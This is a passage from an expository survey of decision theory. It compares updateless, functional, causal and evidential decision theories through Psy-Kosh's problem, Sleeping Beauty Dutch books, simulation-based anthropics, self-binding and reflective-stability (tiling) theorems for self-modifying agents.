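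The post asked readers to find the error in the $910 and did not accept "UDT requires 'nay'" as an answer. One commenter replied that this was like asking for the error in refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. Others thought Charlie was taking too much credit, since after tails he is only one of nine people who decide. If he counts a ninth of the donation after tails, "yea" is worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These are exactly a fifth of $550 and $700, so the correction restores the original ranking. But Charlie cares about the size of the donation, not his share of the credit. If the coin lands tails and the other eight say "yea", his answer determines whether the donation is $1,000 or nothing.

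Charlie's decision depends on what he thinks his answer shows about the others' answers. A CDT agent takes their answers as given and sticks with whichever policy it expects them to follow. An EDT agent that regards its own answer as strong evidence of theirs compares $910 with $700 and says "yea". If all ten people are EDT agents of this kind, they will raise $550 on average when they could have raised $700.

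### The case for the later standpoint

Many academic philosophers think that an agent should act on what it now knows, even if an earlier plan would have had it act differently. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues this against Yudkowsky and Soares. He criticizes FDT, but his argument applies equally to UDT. He imagines someone who is being blackmailed and can escape ruin by paying $1, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. FDT advises against paying, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because, for this person, "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

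MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, states the same idea as a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each option will yield should take the option that yields the most. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen heads is certain of both, so under this principle it should refuse. The principle does not cover Charlie, who is still unsure about the coin. But if an agent should act on its present knowledge when it is certain, it is hard to see why it should go back to older probabilities when its present probability is 0.9.

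In MacAskill's example, *Bomb*, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. Under FDT, the person should take Left. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left even when it holds a bomb carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100. But the person can see the bomb and will certainly burn to death if they take Left.

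Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also mean earning less. Suppose a good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin that wins $2 or loses $1. The predictor pays the $2 only to someone who would have paid the $1 after losing. A person who follows the principle would not pay after losing, so they cannot win either. Over many such offers, they earn nothing, while people who would pay earn an average of 50 cents per offer. Someone who has just lost can accept all of this and still keep the dollar. Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdicts from neutral premises.

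### More utility by which measure

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that FDT agents get more utility. MacAskill finds several versions of this claim in their paper. Sometimes they mean utility over an agent's lifetime, sometimes the average over many repetitions of one dilemma, and sometimes success in a class of "fair" problems that they do not fully define. Lifetime utility depends on what the world is like, and in a world that burned FDT agents at the stake, MacAskill would want his child to follow some other theory. In the standard dilemmas, defenders of each theory say that their own choice has the highest expected utility, and they disagree about how to calculate it. Scoring the theories by FDT's method therefore begs the question.

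Schwarz argues more specifically that, among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also includes how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. In a later comment, he says he prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He adds that he can't prove his test is the right one.

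In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. Among men who exist, those who follow CDT lead better lives. FDT looks better only if the comparison includes the men who would never have been born.

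Demski replied to MacAskill that, for UDT at least, the claim clearly means that UDT gets the highest expected utility according to its own prior. MacAskill had already seen a version of this reply and thought it led to silly advice. Suppose that a man starts out believing he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tries both and finds he prefers hummus. Maximizing expected utility according to his prior seems to mean ordering avocado. Demski answered that it doesn't, because the prior is used to rank policies, and "order whichever I turn out to like" scores higher than "order avocado whatever I learn". The objection fails for the same reason that Dai's agent could learn from the colours of the balls it drew.

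Demski also proposed a rule for stating decision problems. Anyone who poses a problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. In *Bomb*, the process nearly always gives people who would take Left a Left box with no bomb. The rule makes the prior clear, but it does not show why an agent should keep using it after learning more. Psy-Kosh's rules describe the whole process by which Charlie becomes a decider, and he needs all of them to calculate the $910.

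### Keeping faith with one's past self

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026) suggests that UDT and FDT describe what it would have been good to commit oneself to, rather than what it is rational to choose. This would let the critics keep the word "rational". On this view, a person who acts on UDT or FDT is cooperating with their past self. The author invites readers to make a general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment and then faces *Bomb* still takes Left, after a long struggle, because taking Right would betray their past self.

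On this view, Charlie says "nay" because the ten of them would have agreed on "nay" if they had met beforehand. This motive is recognisable and requires no strange claims about changing the past. The view also covers cases that MacAskill's alternative, which uses CDT to assess both dispositions and acts, does not. In counterfactual mugging, according to the proposal, someone who has already seen how a deterministic coin landed knows that it could not have landed otherwise, so a disposition to pay no longer looks worth having.

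The problem with this proposal is that Charlie may never have promised anything. Loyalty to a promise one would have made is weaker than loyalty to a promise one did make, and if a person feels no such loyalty, the proposal gives them no reason to act against their present judgement. It does give them a reason to commit themselves for the future, but that is a separate argument about precommitment. The author prefers a different framing and thinks this one ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the underlying metaphysics.

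### Dividing credence among one's copies

Even if neither side can show that its standpoint is right, the agent's present calculation may contain a mistake. A good place to look for one is in bets offered to Sleeping Beauty, the forgetful sleeper who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Christopher Hitchcock devised a *Dutch book* for her, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. On Sunday, before she falls asleep, she can pay 15 for a ticket worth 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she can pay 10 for a ticket worth 20 if it landed heads. If she buys every ticket, she loses 5 either way. After heads, she loses 15 on the Sunday ticket and gains 10 on the waking ticket. After tails, she gains 15 on the Sunday ticket and loses 20 on the two waking tickets.

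Whether she buys the waking ticket depends on both her beliefs and her decision theory. With SSA, she gives heads a probability of ½. If she then follows CDT, she expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so she will buy at even a tiny discount. If she follows EDT, she assumes that after tails she buys on both days, so she expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and refuses. With SIA, she gives heads a probability of ⅓. If she then follows CDT, she expects ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10 ≈ −3.3 and also refuses.

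Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that this is no accident. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, sets out the argument. Let P(W) be the prior probability of a world W, let N_W be the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and let X_W be what one ticket gains or loses there. A CDT agent with SIA probabilities and an EDT agent with SSA probabilities both buy the ticket when

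Σ_W P(W) × N_W × X_W > 0

For the CDT agent, the factor N_W comes from its beliefs, since SIA gives more weight to worlds with more wakings. For the EDT agent, it comes from the stakes, since that agent counts the ticket once per waking. Either way, the sum is the expected value of always buying, calculated with the prior.

The same reasoning works for choices other than bets. Let h be a complete history of the world. Suppose the agent takes action a whenever it observes o and otherwise follows its policy. Write P_a(h) for the probability of h in that case, n(h) for the number of times the agent observes o in h, and U(h) for the utility of h. SSA divides the probability of each history equally among the n(h) places where the agent might be, so each place gets a credence of

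P_a(h) / (n(h) × P(o))

where P(o) is the chance that the agent observes o at least once. An EDT agent assumes that it takes a in all n(h) places, so it counts the whole of U(h) at each of them. Adding up the places gives

n(h) × U(h) × P_a(h) / (n(h) × P(o)) = U(h) × P_a(h) / P(o)

The number of copies cancels out. P(o) is the same for every action, because what the agent does when it observes o cannot affect whether it observes o for the first time. If the agent's choice at o also doesn't affect histories in which o never occurs, ranking actions by this sum is the same as ranking them by the prior. When there is only one observation, an EDT agent with SSA therefore picks the updateless policy. A CDT agent with SIA will keep that policy if it already follows it, but may also keep a worse one.

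Using SSA removes the conflict on the three-exit road. Every trip reaches the first exit, so the driver learns nothing about what kind of trip he is on by arriving at an exit, and SSA doesn't change the probabilities of the trips. He values the half-and-half policy at 6.5 and the policy of always leaving at 7, just as he did before setting out. The figure of 7.14 came from SIA, which gives long trips more weight. An EDT agent that uses SIA counts its copies twice, once in its beliefs and again when it treats its choice as controlling what all the copies do.

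Writers on Sleeping Beauty still disagree about which pairing to prefer. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends a probability of one half for heads and argues that CDT is the wrong theory for the problem. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) drops the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets and considers a strategy that is optimal in the long run. He finds that the best way to bet is the same before and during the experiment, and that Beauty avoids Dutch books if she assigns heads a probability of one third but not if she assigns it one half.

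Pairing EDT with SSA doesn't make the best policy easier to find, since with one observation the agent does the same calculation as an updateless agent. According to *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), this calculation is hard for a forgetful agent, because it is NP-complete to tell whether some policy is worth at least a given amount or every policy falls short of that amount by a fixed margin. Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-complete problems. Standard optimisation algorithms are better suited to finding policies that pass the CDT test, which is a practical reason to look for such policies even though some are poor.

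The cancellation also fails when an agent's choice at o affects histories without o, because the derivation assumed that it makes no difference to them. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging Omega predicts without running a copy of the agent. The agent then never hears the request for $100 in the histories where the coin lands tails, but its policy still determines whether it receives $10,000 there. An EDT agent with SSA drops those histories and refuses to pay. It knows where it is, so in this case updating alone produces the conflict.

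### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer found that the cancellation also fails when an agent's situations are alike but look different. In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and forgets the first waking. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin gives grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the second coin gave the opposite colour.

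| Monday, Tuesday | Probability | First ticket | Later tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | ¼ | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | ¼ | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, white | ¼ | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | ¼ | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The first ticket is worth buying, since it gains 1 on average. Always buying the later ones loses ½ × 24 − ½ × 18 = 3 on average, so the updateless policy is to refuse them. Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Three of the four rows contain exactly one white room and the fourth contains none, so SIA and SSA both give each of those three rows probability one third. A CDT agent values the ticket at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if it buys in a white room, it would surely buy in a black one too, so it values the ticket at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4 and buys. By symmetry it also buys in black rooms, so it is certain to lose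 2 overall.

Conitzer traces the error to a biased sample. When Beauty sees white walls, she rules out the row with a black room and a grey one, which is the only row where buying in a black room loses her money. She still counts the profit from buying in a black room in the other rows, so the ticket looks better than it is. SSA cannot correct this, because no row contains two white rooms for her to divide her credence between.

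Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to a person on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. A brain scan could even have shown Beauty that the colour of the walls has no influence on how she decides. The example also works without amnesia. Two women with the same psychology and a shared bank account could wake in separate rooms, one white and one black, and would lose money in the same way. Conitzer grants that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality when two people incur it together.

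Charlie is in much the same position as those two women. If the ten people were copies who could not tell themselves apart, "I am a decider" would be true of somebody in every round. SSA would keep the probability of tails at one half, and an EDT agent would value "yea" at $550. But Charlie knows that he is Charlie, so when he learns that he is a decider, he rules out nine tenths of the heads rounds. In each round he rules out, the sole decider is someone else who thinks as he does, says "yea" and raises only $100. Charlie's probability of 0.9 for tails is correct, and no rule about location would change it.

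Two changes bring the EDT agent back to the updateless answer, and both work because Beauty no longer updates on the colour of the walls. The first is to treat white and black as the same observation, because they call for the same decision. Beauty then gives "opposite" a probability of one half, values the later tickets at ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, and refuses them. A commenter on Psy-Kosh's problem made the equivalent suggestion for Charlie, arguing that the deciders as a group learn nothing when they hear that they are the deciders. The second is to notice the colour without using it to rule out any rows, as UDT 1.0 does.

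### "I may be the simulation"

A predictor might need to run something very like the agent to predict it. An agent that realises this may wonder whether it is the original or the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with Newcomb's problem, where the transparent box contains $1,000 and the opaque one may contain $1,000,000. If the agent is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put the million in it. If it is the original, taking only the opaque box forfeits $1,000. At even odds, a CDT agent that cares about the original's winnings expects one-boxing to be better by ½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

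The odds of being the simulation matter more when the predictor is unreliable. Suppose it tosses a coin, simulates the agent after tails, and fills the opaque box at random after heads, so that it is right 75% of the time. The agent is then like Sleeping Beauty, with one possible location after heads and two after tails. SIA gives a probability of one third to being the simulation, and SSA gives one quarter. With $1,000 in the transparent box, a CDT agent takes one box under either rule. If that box held $400,000, taking one box would still have the higher expected payoff under the prior, at $750,000 against $650,000. A CDT agent using SIA would still take one box, since ⅓ × 1,000,000 is more than ⅔ × 400,000, but one using SSA would take both, since ¼ × 1,000,000 is less than ¾ × 400,000.

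The same argument works for counterfactual mugging if Omega runs a copy of the agent, but it only half works for *Bomb*. Suppose that the simulation and the real person both see a bomb in Left, and that both care only about what happens to the real person. If they expect to take Left, the real person will almost never see a bomb there, so anyone who does see one is almost certainly the simulation and can safely take Left. But if they expect to take Right, the real person nearly always sees a bomb. Each then assigns an even chance to being real, and an even chance of burning to death is far too great a risk to take to save $100. Both policies are therefore self-ratifying, and the possibility of being a simulation supports Left only for someone who already expects to take it. A commenter on MacAskill's essay noted that it does not specify what the simulation sees. If the simulation sees no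 bomb, then a person who sees one knows that they are real.

Many predictors do not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction all the same, on the view that what counts as oneself depends only on how a thing behaves. They then ask how far this can go. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora, in which a drug makes Theodora forget and she has to cooperate at two separate wakings for it to count. If she does, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and otherwise 0 and 2. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

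1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, did what the majority did five times out of six, and did the opposite otherwise. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA, Dorothea's probability of being simulated is 6/7. A CDT agent with that belief can settle on any of three policies. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best of all policies, with an expected value of about 2.19 under the prior. Never cooperating has an expected value of about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, the worst of all policies, has one of about 1.68.

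The general results depend on how smoothly the behaviour of the predictor or twin varies with the agent's policy.

| How the other party's behaviour depends on the agent's policy | What CDT can achieve with suitable beliefs |
|---|---|
| The other party is an exact copy | The best policy passes the test with SIA |
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | The same, in a model with a fixed number of simulations |
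| Any continuous function | Policies that pass in ever closer simulation models approach the best policies |
| Any differentiable function | The best policy passes, with no need for a simulation model |
| A function with jumps | In some problems, no reasonable beliefs allow the best policy to pass |

For the differentiable case, Cooper and colleagues define a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. If the agent shifts its policy slightly towards some action, the other party's behaviour also shifts at some rate. The agent's credence in being at a place where the other party acts is proportional to how often it expects that place to occur, multiplied by a weight that reflects this rate. The agent also adjusts what it takes its action to do there, so that the total effect matches that of a small change in policy. In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug sometimes confuses Dorothea,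 and Theodora's behaviour depends on a square root. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce that behaviour, but under the new rule Dorothea can give a probability of 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora. Cooperating then gains her 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates, which is the best policy.

This is hard to regard as something Dorothea has learned about her situation, since she knows her own name and the rule allows infinitely many other sets of weights that would serve her equally well. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) objects to choosing beliefs for that purpose, and treats SIA and its rivals as rules for inferring what the world is like from one's observations. On that view, an agent has good reason to think it may be a simulation if the predictor probably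 runs simulations, and the conflict with the updateless policy may then disappear. If the predictor only reads a personality test, the agent's only reason to adopt the belief would be that it leads to the best policy, so the agent would already need a reason to want that policy.

Cooper and colleagues prove that sometimes no beliefs meeting two conditions will lead a CDT agent to follow the best policy. First, if an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, the agent must give some credence to being that copy, and must expect its choice in that case to make the copy more likely to act the same way. Second, the agent must give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. In one example, the agent can take $1 or pass the turn to a partner who knows the agent's policy. The partner hands over $2 if that policy gave no chance to passing, and nothing otherwise.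 Always taking the $1 is the best policy, since the partner gives nothing if the policy allows any chance of passing. But a CDT agent following this policy sees that it would get $2 if it passed just this once. Believing that it might be the partner could not stop it from passing, because the partner never gets a turn under this policy and the second condition therefore rules that belief out.

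## Reflective stability and the wish to change oneself

An updating agent cannot always find beliefs that lead it to the best policy, but it may reach that policy by changing how it decides. Suppose it learns about counterfactual mugging before Omega tosses the coin. By its current probabilities, paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing, but it foresees that after heads it will update and refuse. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $4,950 for a device that will hand over the $100 automatically. A UDT agent has no use for the device, because it will hand over the money anyway.

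This suggests an argument for UDT with three premises:

1. An updating agent that foresees counterfactual mugging would pay to bind itself.
2. A theory of choice that recommends its own replacement is defective.
3. UDT does not recommend its own replacement.

The argument relies on a standard that the updating agent already accepts, since the agent itself calculates the $4,950 before seeing the coin. But each of the three premises holds only under certain conditions. Even if all three are true, they count against updating theories without showing that UDT is the only stable alternative.

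### When an updating agent wants to bind itself

To bind oneself is to commit irrevocably to a future course of action. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two ways of understanding this. On the first, the agent has enough willpower to carry out any plan it makes. This would not help an agent that always follows CDT or EDT, because it could never carry out a plan that its theory recommends abandoning. On the second, the agent has an extra option that leads straight to the outcome the plan would have produced. The device helps such an agent because it is an option of this second kind.

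A CDT agent wants the device only if Omega will make its prediction later. If Omega has already made it, the agent regards the prediction as fixed, so the device would cost it $100 half the time and gain it nothing. It would refuse the device even for free. In Meacham's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent will still take both boxes and get only $1,000, however early in life it has the chance to bind itself. An EDT agent would accept the device even after Omega's prediction, because having the device is evidence that Omega predicted payment. It stops wanting the device only when it learns that the coin landed heads.

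EDT agents also want to bind themselves in some cases where CDT agents have no need to. Meacham gives an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It therefore expects to lose $7 over the series, while a CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. Before the series begins, the EDT agent would want to bind itself to bet on the Yankees.

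A CDT agent can be selective about which commitments it wants to make. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering it two. One makes it take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem and comes into force before the prediction. The other stops it from smoking, in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. The agent accepts the first commitment because it will lead the predictor to fill the opaque box, and rejects the second because it will do nothing about the lesion. CDT treats the two problems alike at the moment of choice, but beforehand a CDT agent can tell that its policy affects the prediction and not the lesion.

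### Whether the wish is a defect

Demski and colleagues hold that a theory that recommends switching to another theory is in some sense inconsistent. Meacham discusses a test along these lines that Brian Skyrms proposed in 1982. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A theory is *self-recommending* if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

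Failing this test is not always a fault. An agent that has seen a coin land heads, but expects to forget it, may wish that its later self would bet on heads. An agent that expects its desires to change may want to restrain its later self. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go and not drink, but she should stay at home if she expects to give in. Meacham excludes such cases by considering only agents who expect to update correctly, keep their present desires and follow their theory.

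CDT and EDT still fail in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. They recommend taking both boxes whatever the agent sees, so a good predictor leaves the large box empty. Before looking, an EDT agent would rather be someone who takes only the large box, even if they see that it is empty.

CDT can fail without any predictor, as in a puzzle by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she had stopped after a hundred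 pieces, she would have had nearly 1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne think Eve is rational but lacks a useful ability, so they do not blame her theory. She would have been fine if she could have bound herself to stop. Meacham uses the name "Binding Principle" for the general claim that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle because it defends the theory's advice in one situation by appealing to another. Eve cannot bind herself, and she still needs advice. The excuse would be better if no theory could help her, but she could stop by following a rule to do what she would have bound herself to do.

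Meacham formulates such a rule, which he calls *cohesive decision theory*. It ranks each strategy S by

Σ_w c₀(w : S) × u₀(w)

where c₀(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for world w on the supposition that it follows S, and u₀(w) is the utility it initially gave to w. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy prescribes for its situation. This is close to UDT 1.1, although Meacham does not treat the choice as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places. He admits that the rule has odd consequences of its own. It sends the alcoholic to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, although she will probably drink.

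A defender of CDT can accept these facts about binding and still deny that they reveal a defect. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, has some sympathy for the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself. But he points out that such an agent makes no decision when the boxes arrive and only executes its plan, like an automaton. It was rational to become that automaton, but it does not follow that anyone could rationally decide to take one box.

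This position is consistent, but it implies that followers of CDT should stop using it whenever they foresee a good predictor. That is acceptable to someone who only wants to assess a single choice, but someone building an agent that can rewrite itself cannot rely on CDT to describe what the agent will do, because the agent will not keep using it.

### Why UDT 1.1 has no wish to change

Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them has no motive to change them. They want to know when an AI system would leave its own safeguards in place. Earlier research dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent proof system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that uses the same system. Agents that reason with probabilities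 avoid this problem, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT.

In Demski and colleagues' model, a self-modifying action sets the agent's response to some other observation. For example, a robot that would otherwise answer "no" at lunch might have a policy of rewiring itself with a soldering iron at breakfast so that it answers "yes". To find the *effective policy*, we replace the rewiring with a pretence that looks the same from outside, and replace "no" at lunch with "yes". If the new responses include further self-modifications, we repeat the procedure until none are left. The result, eff(π), matches the outward behaviour of the original policy π. They assume that the procedure always ends in a single policy, which excludes endless chains of self-modification and, in their model, modifications that might not work.

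They also assume *Policy Fairness*: two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The proof is then very short. Let π be any self-modifying policy. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, it is its own effective policy. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

E[u | the agent follows π] = E[u | the agent follows eff(π)]

A UDT 1.1 agent chooses the policy that maximizes this expectation. For every policy that involves changing itself, it can find an equally good one that does not, so it never strictly prefers to change. In counterfactual mugging, for example, installing the device and simply paying have the same expected value. An updating agent cannot reason like this before the toss, because it will decide again after heads, with different probabilities, and so cannot count on itself to pay without the device.

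The theorem allows a UDT 1.1 agent to be indifferent between keeping its decision procedure and replacing all of it with a list of the responses it would give. If the list used less electricity, the agent would prefer it. The Policy Fairness assumption excludes such savings.

Demski and colleagues do not find the result very satisfying, because a single calculation determines every response and no earlier stage of the agent has to trust a later one. They would prefer to meet what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff call the Vingean Principle, under which an agent should be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. UDT 1.0 looks more promising because it chooses one response while still uncertain about the others.

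### Two results for UDT 1.0

That uncertainty can also give UDT 1.0 a reason to change itself. In the two-button problem, an agent that expects to press red on the other turn presses red now and earns $5. If it could press green on its first turn and also commit itself to pressing green on its second, it would earn $10. It would therefore modify itself, which would move it towards UDT 1.1.

Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. If a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, the agent must rate each response in that policy at least as highly as its own response to the same observation. The two-button agent violates this assumption because it rates a single green press below a single red one, even though always pressing green is the better policy.

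Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did strictly prefer one at some observation. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its whole policy is exactly as good as the policy itself. By Policy Coordination, the agent must then rate the effective version's response, which only looks like self-modification, at least as highly as actual self-modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

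Ties aside, Policy Coordination assumes that the agent is never stuck in a locally optimal policy while a better one exists. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the best policy to other locally optimal ones, because it applies only when the agent is not stuck in this way. Demski and colleagues also criticize the assumption, calling it bold and unjustifiable. They complain that the agent's trust in itself comes from assuming that it thinks its own decisions are good, when it should come from how the agent decides.

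Their other theorem about UDT 1.0 uses five narrower assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying action fixes exactly one response, to a different observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to, and then giving the fixed response anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: suppose the agent knows only that its other response will come from the best pair of responses, and not what that response is. It still expects at least as much utility as it expects from the best pair it could name.
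- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the response which is best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will choose.

Let m be an action at observation o that fixes response b at observation o′. The proof moves from the expected utility of m to that of an ordinary action, meaning one that modifies nothing, and no step lowers the expected utility.

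| What the agent supposes | Expected utility compared with the row above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It takes m at o | – | – |
| It pretends to take m, and gives b at o′ | Equal | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| It gives the best pair of responses, with an ordinary action at o | At least as high | The pair above is one of the candidates |
| It takes the best ordinary action at o, and at o′ gives whatever belongs to the best pair | At least as high | Faith in Joint Argmax |
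| It takes the best ordinary action at o, and at o′ gives whatever is best on its own | Equal | Action Coordination |
| It takes the best ordinary action at o | Equal | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

So m is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent reaches this conclusion without predicting its response at o′, as Demski and colleagues wanted.

Demski and colleagues also doubt this proof, above all its assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. Suppose an agent values its best pair of responses at 10, but thinks there is an even chance that its later calculation will pick a response worth only 4. It values "whatever the calculation picks" at 7, so it would rather fix the good response now. The theorem therefore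 doesn't cover an agent with ordinary doubts about its own future reasoning. The proof also requires the agent to hold accurate probabilities about its own probabilities, and the known framework for doing this without contradiction takes too much computation to be practical.

Action Coordination excludes the two-button agent again, because red is the best response for a single press but two greens are the best pair. A further problem is that, under Limited Self-Modification, an agent can be stable because the changes open to it are too small. Suppose there are three turns, with 10 for three greens, 5 for three reds and nothing for any mixture, and the agent is certain that it will press red on the other two. If it pressed green and fixed one other press as green, it would earn nothing, because the remaining press would still be red. The agent therefore doesn't want to make any change it is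 allowed to make, and it earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

Demski and colleagues think the limit on self-modification could be relaxed considerably, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time. In *Coherent Care*, Demski is still looking for an achievable next theorem.

### Which problems are fair

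Every tiling theorem needs some assumption about fairness, since otherwise the environment could punish agents for being stable. Yudkowsky and Soares mention alphabetical decision theory, which picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor rewarded only followers of this rule, any agent that cared about the reward would want to adopt it, but that would hardly show that the agent's previous theory was bad. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider only problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They claim that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in these problems.

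"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" concedes that it has no satisfactory formal definition of fairness. Suppose that someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on actions, but the FDT agent always receives it, while other agents can avoid it by acting differently.

Schwarz develops the point with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The agent again faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque one, but now a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she found that the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so people who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and people who would take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this less fair than the original, in which the predictor rewards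 the opposite disposition.

Newcomb's Revenge is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in another problem. But it satisfies Demski and colleagues' Policy Fairness, since what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem is part of its policy. UDT 1.1 can therefore handle it like any other case. If the agent's prior makes the two problems equally likely and the predictions are perfect, taking one box in the original problem averages $500,500 across the two problems and taking two averages $501,000, so a UDT 1.1 agent would take two. It would take one only if it thought the original problem was at least slightly more likely than the Revenge.

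So Newcomb's Revenge does not make UDT unstable, but it shows that UDT supports one-boxing only given certain beliefs about which problems are common. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that these beliefs are correct, because people often reward those they judge trustworthy and seldom behave like the demon. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cooperation may not be a Newcomb's problem.

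### When changing oneself differs from choosing later

Policy Fairness also excludes cases in which fixing an action in advance has different implications from choosing it at the time. Suppose that two similar UDT agents will play a prisoner's dilemma tomorrow, again for 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector. If both deliberate tomorrow, their choices will match, so they will cooperate. But today, only one of them can fix its move. The other can't detect this, and nothing it does tomorrow will mirror it. If the first agent fixes its move as defection, the other will still cooperate, and the first will get 3.

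A UDT agent would take that chance. Fixing a defection is worth 3, while pretending to fix it and then choosing to defect tomorrow is worth 1. The two policies have the same effective policy but different expected utilities, which violates Policy Fairness.

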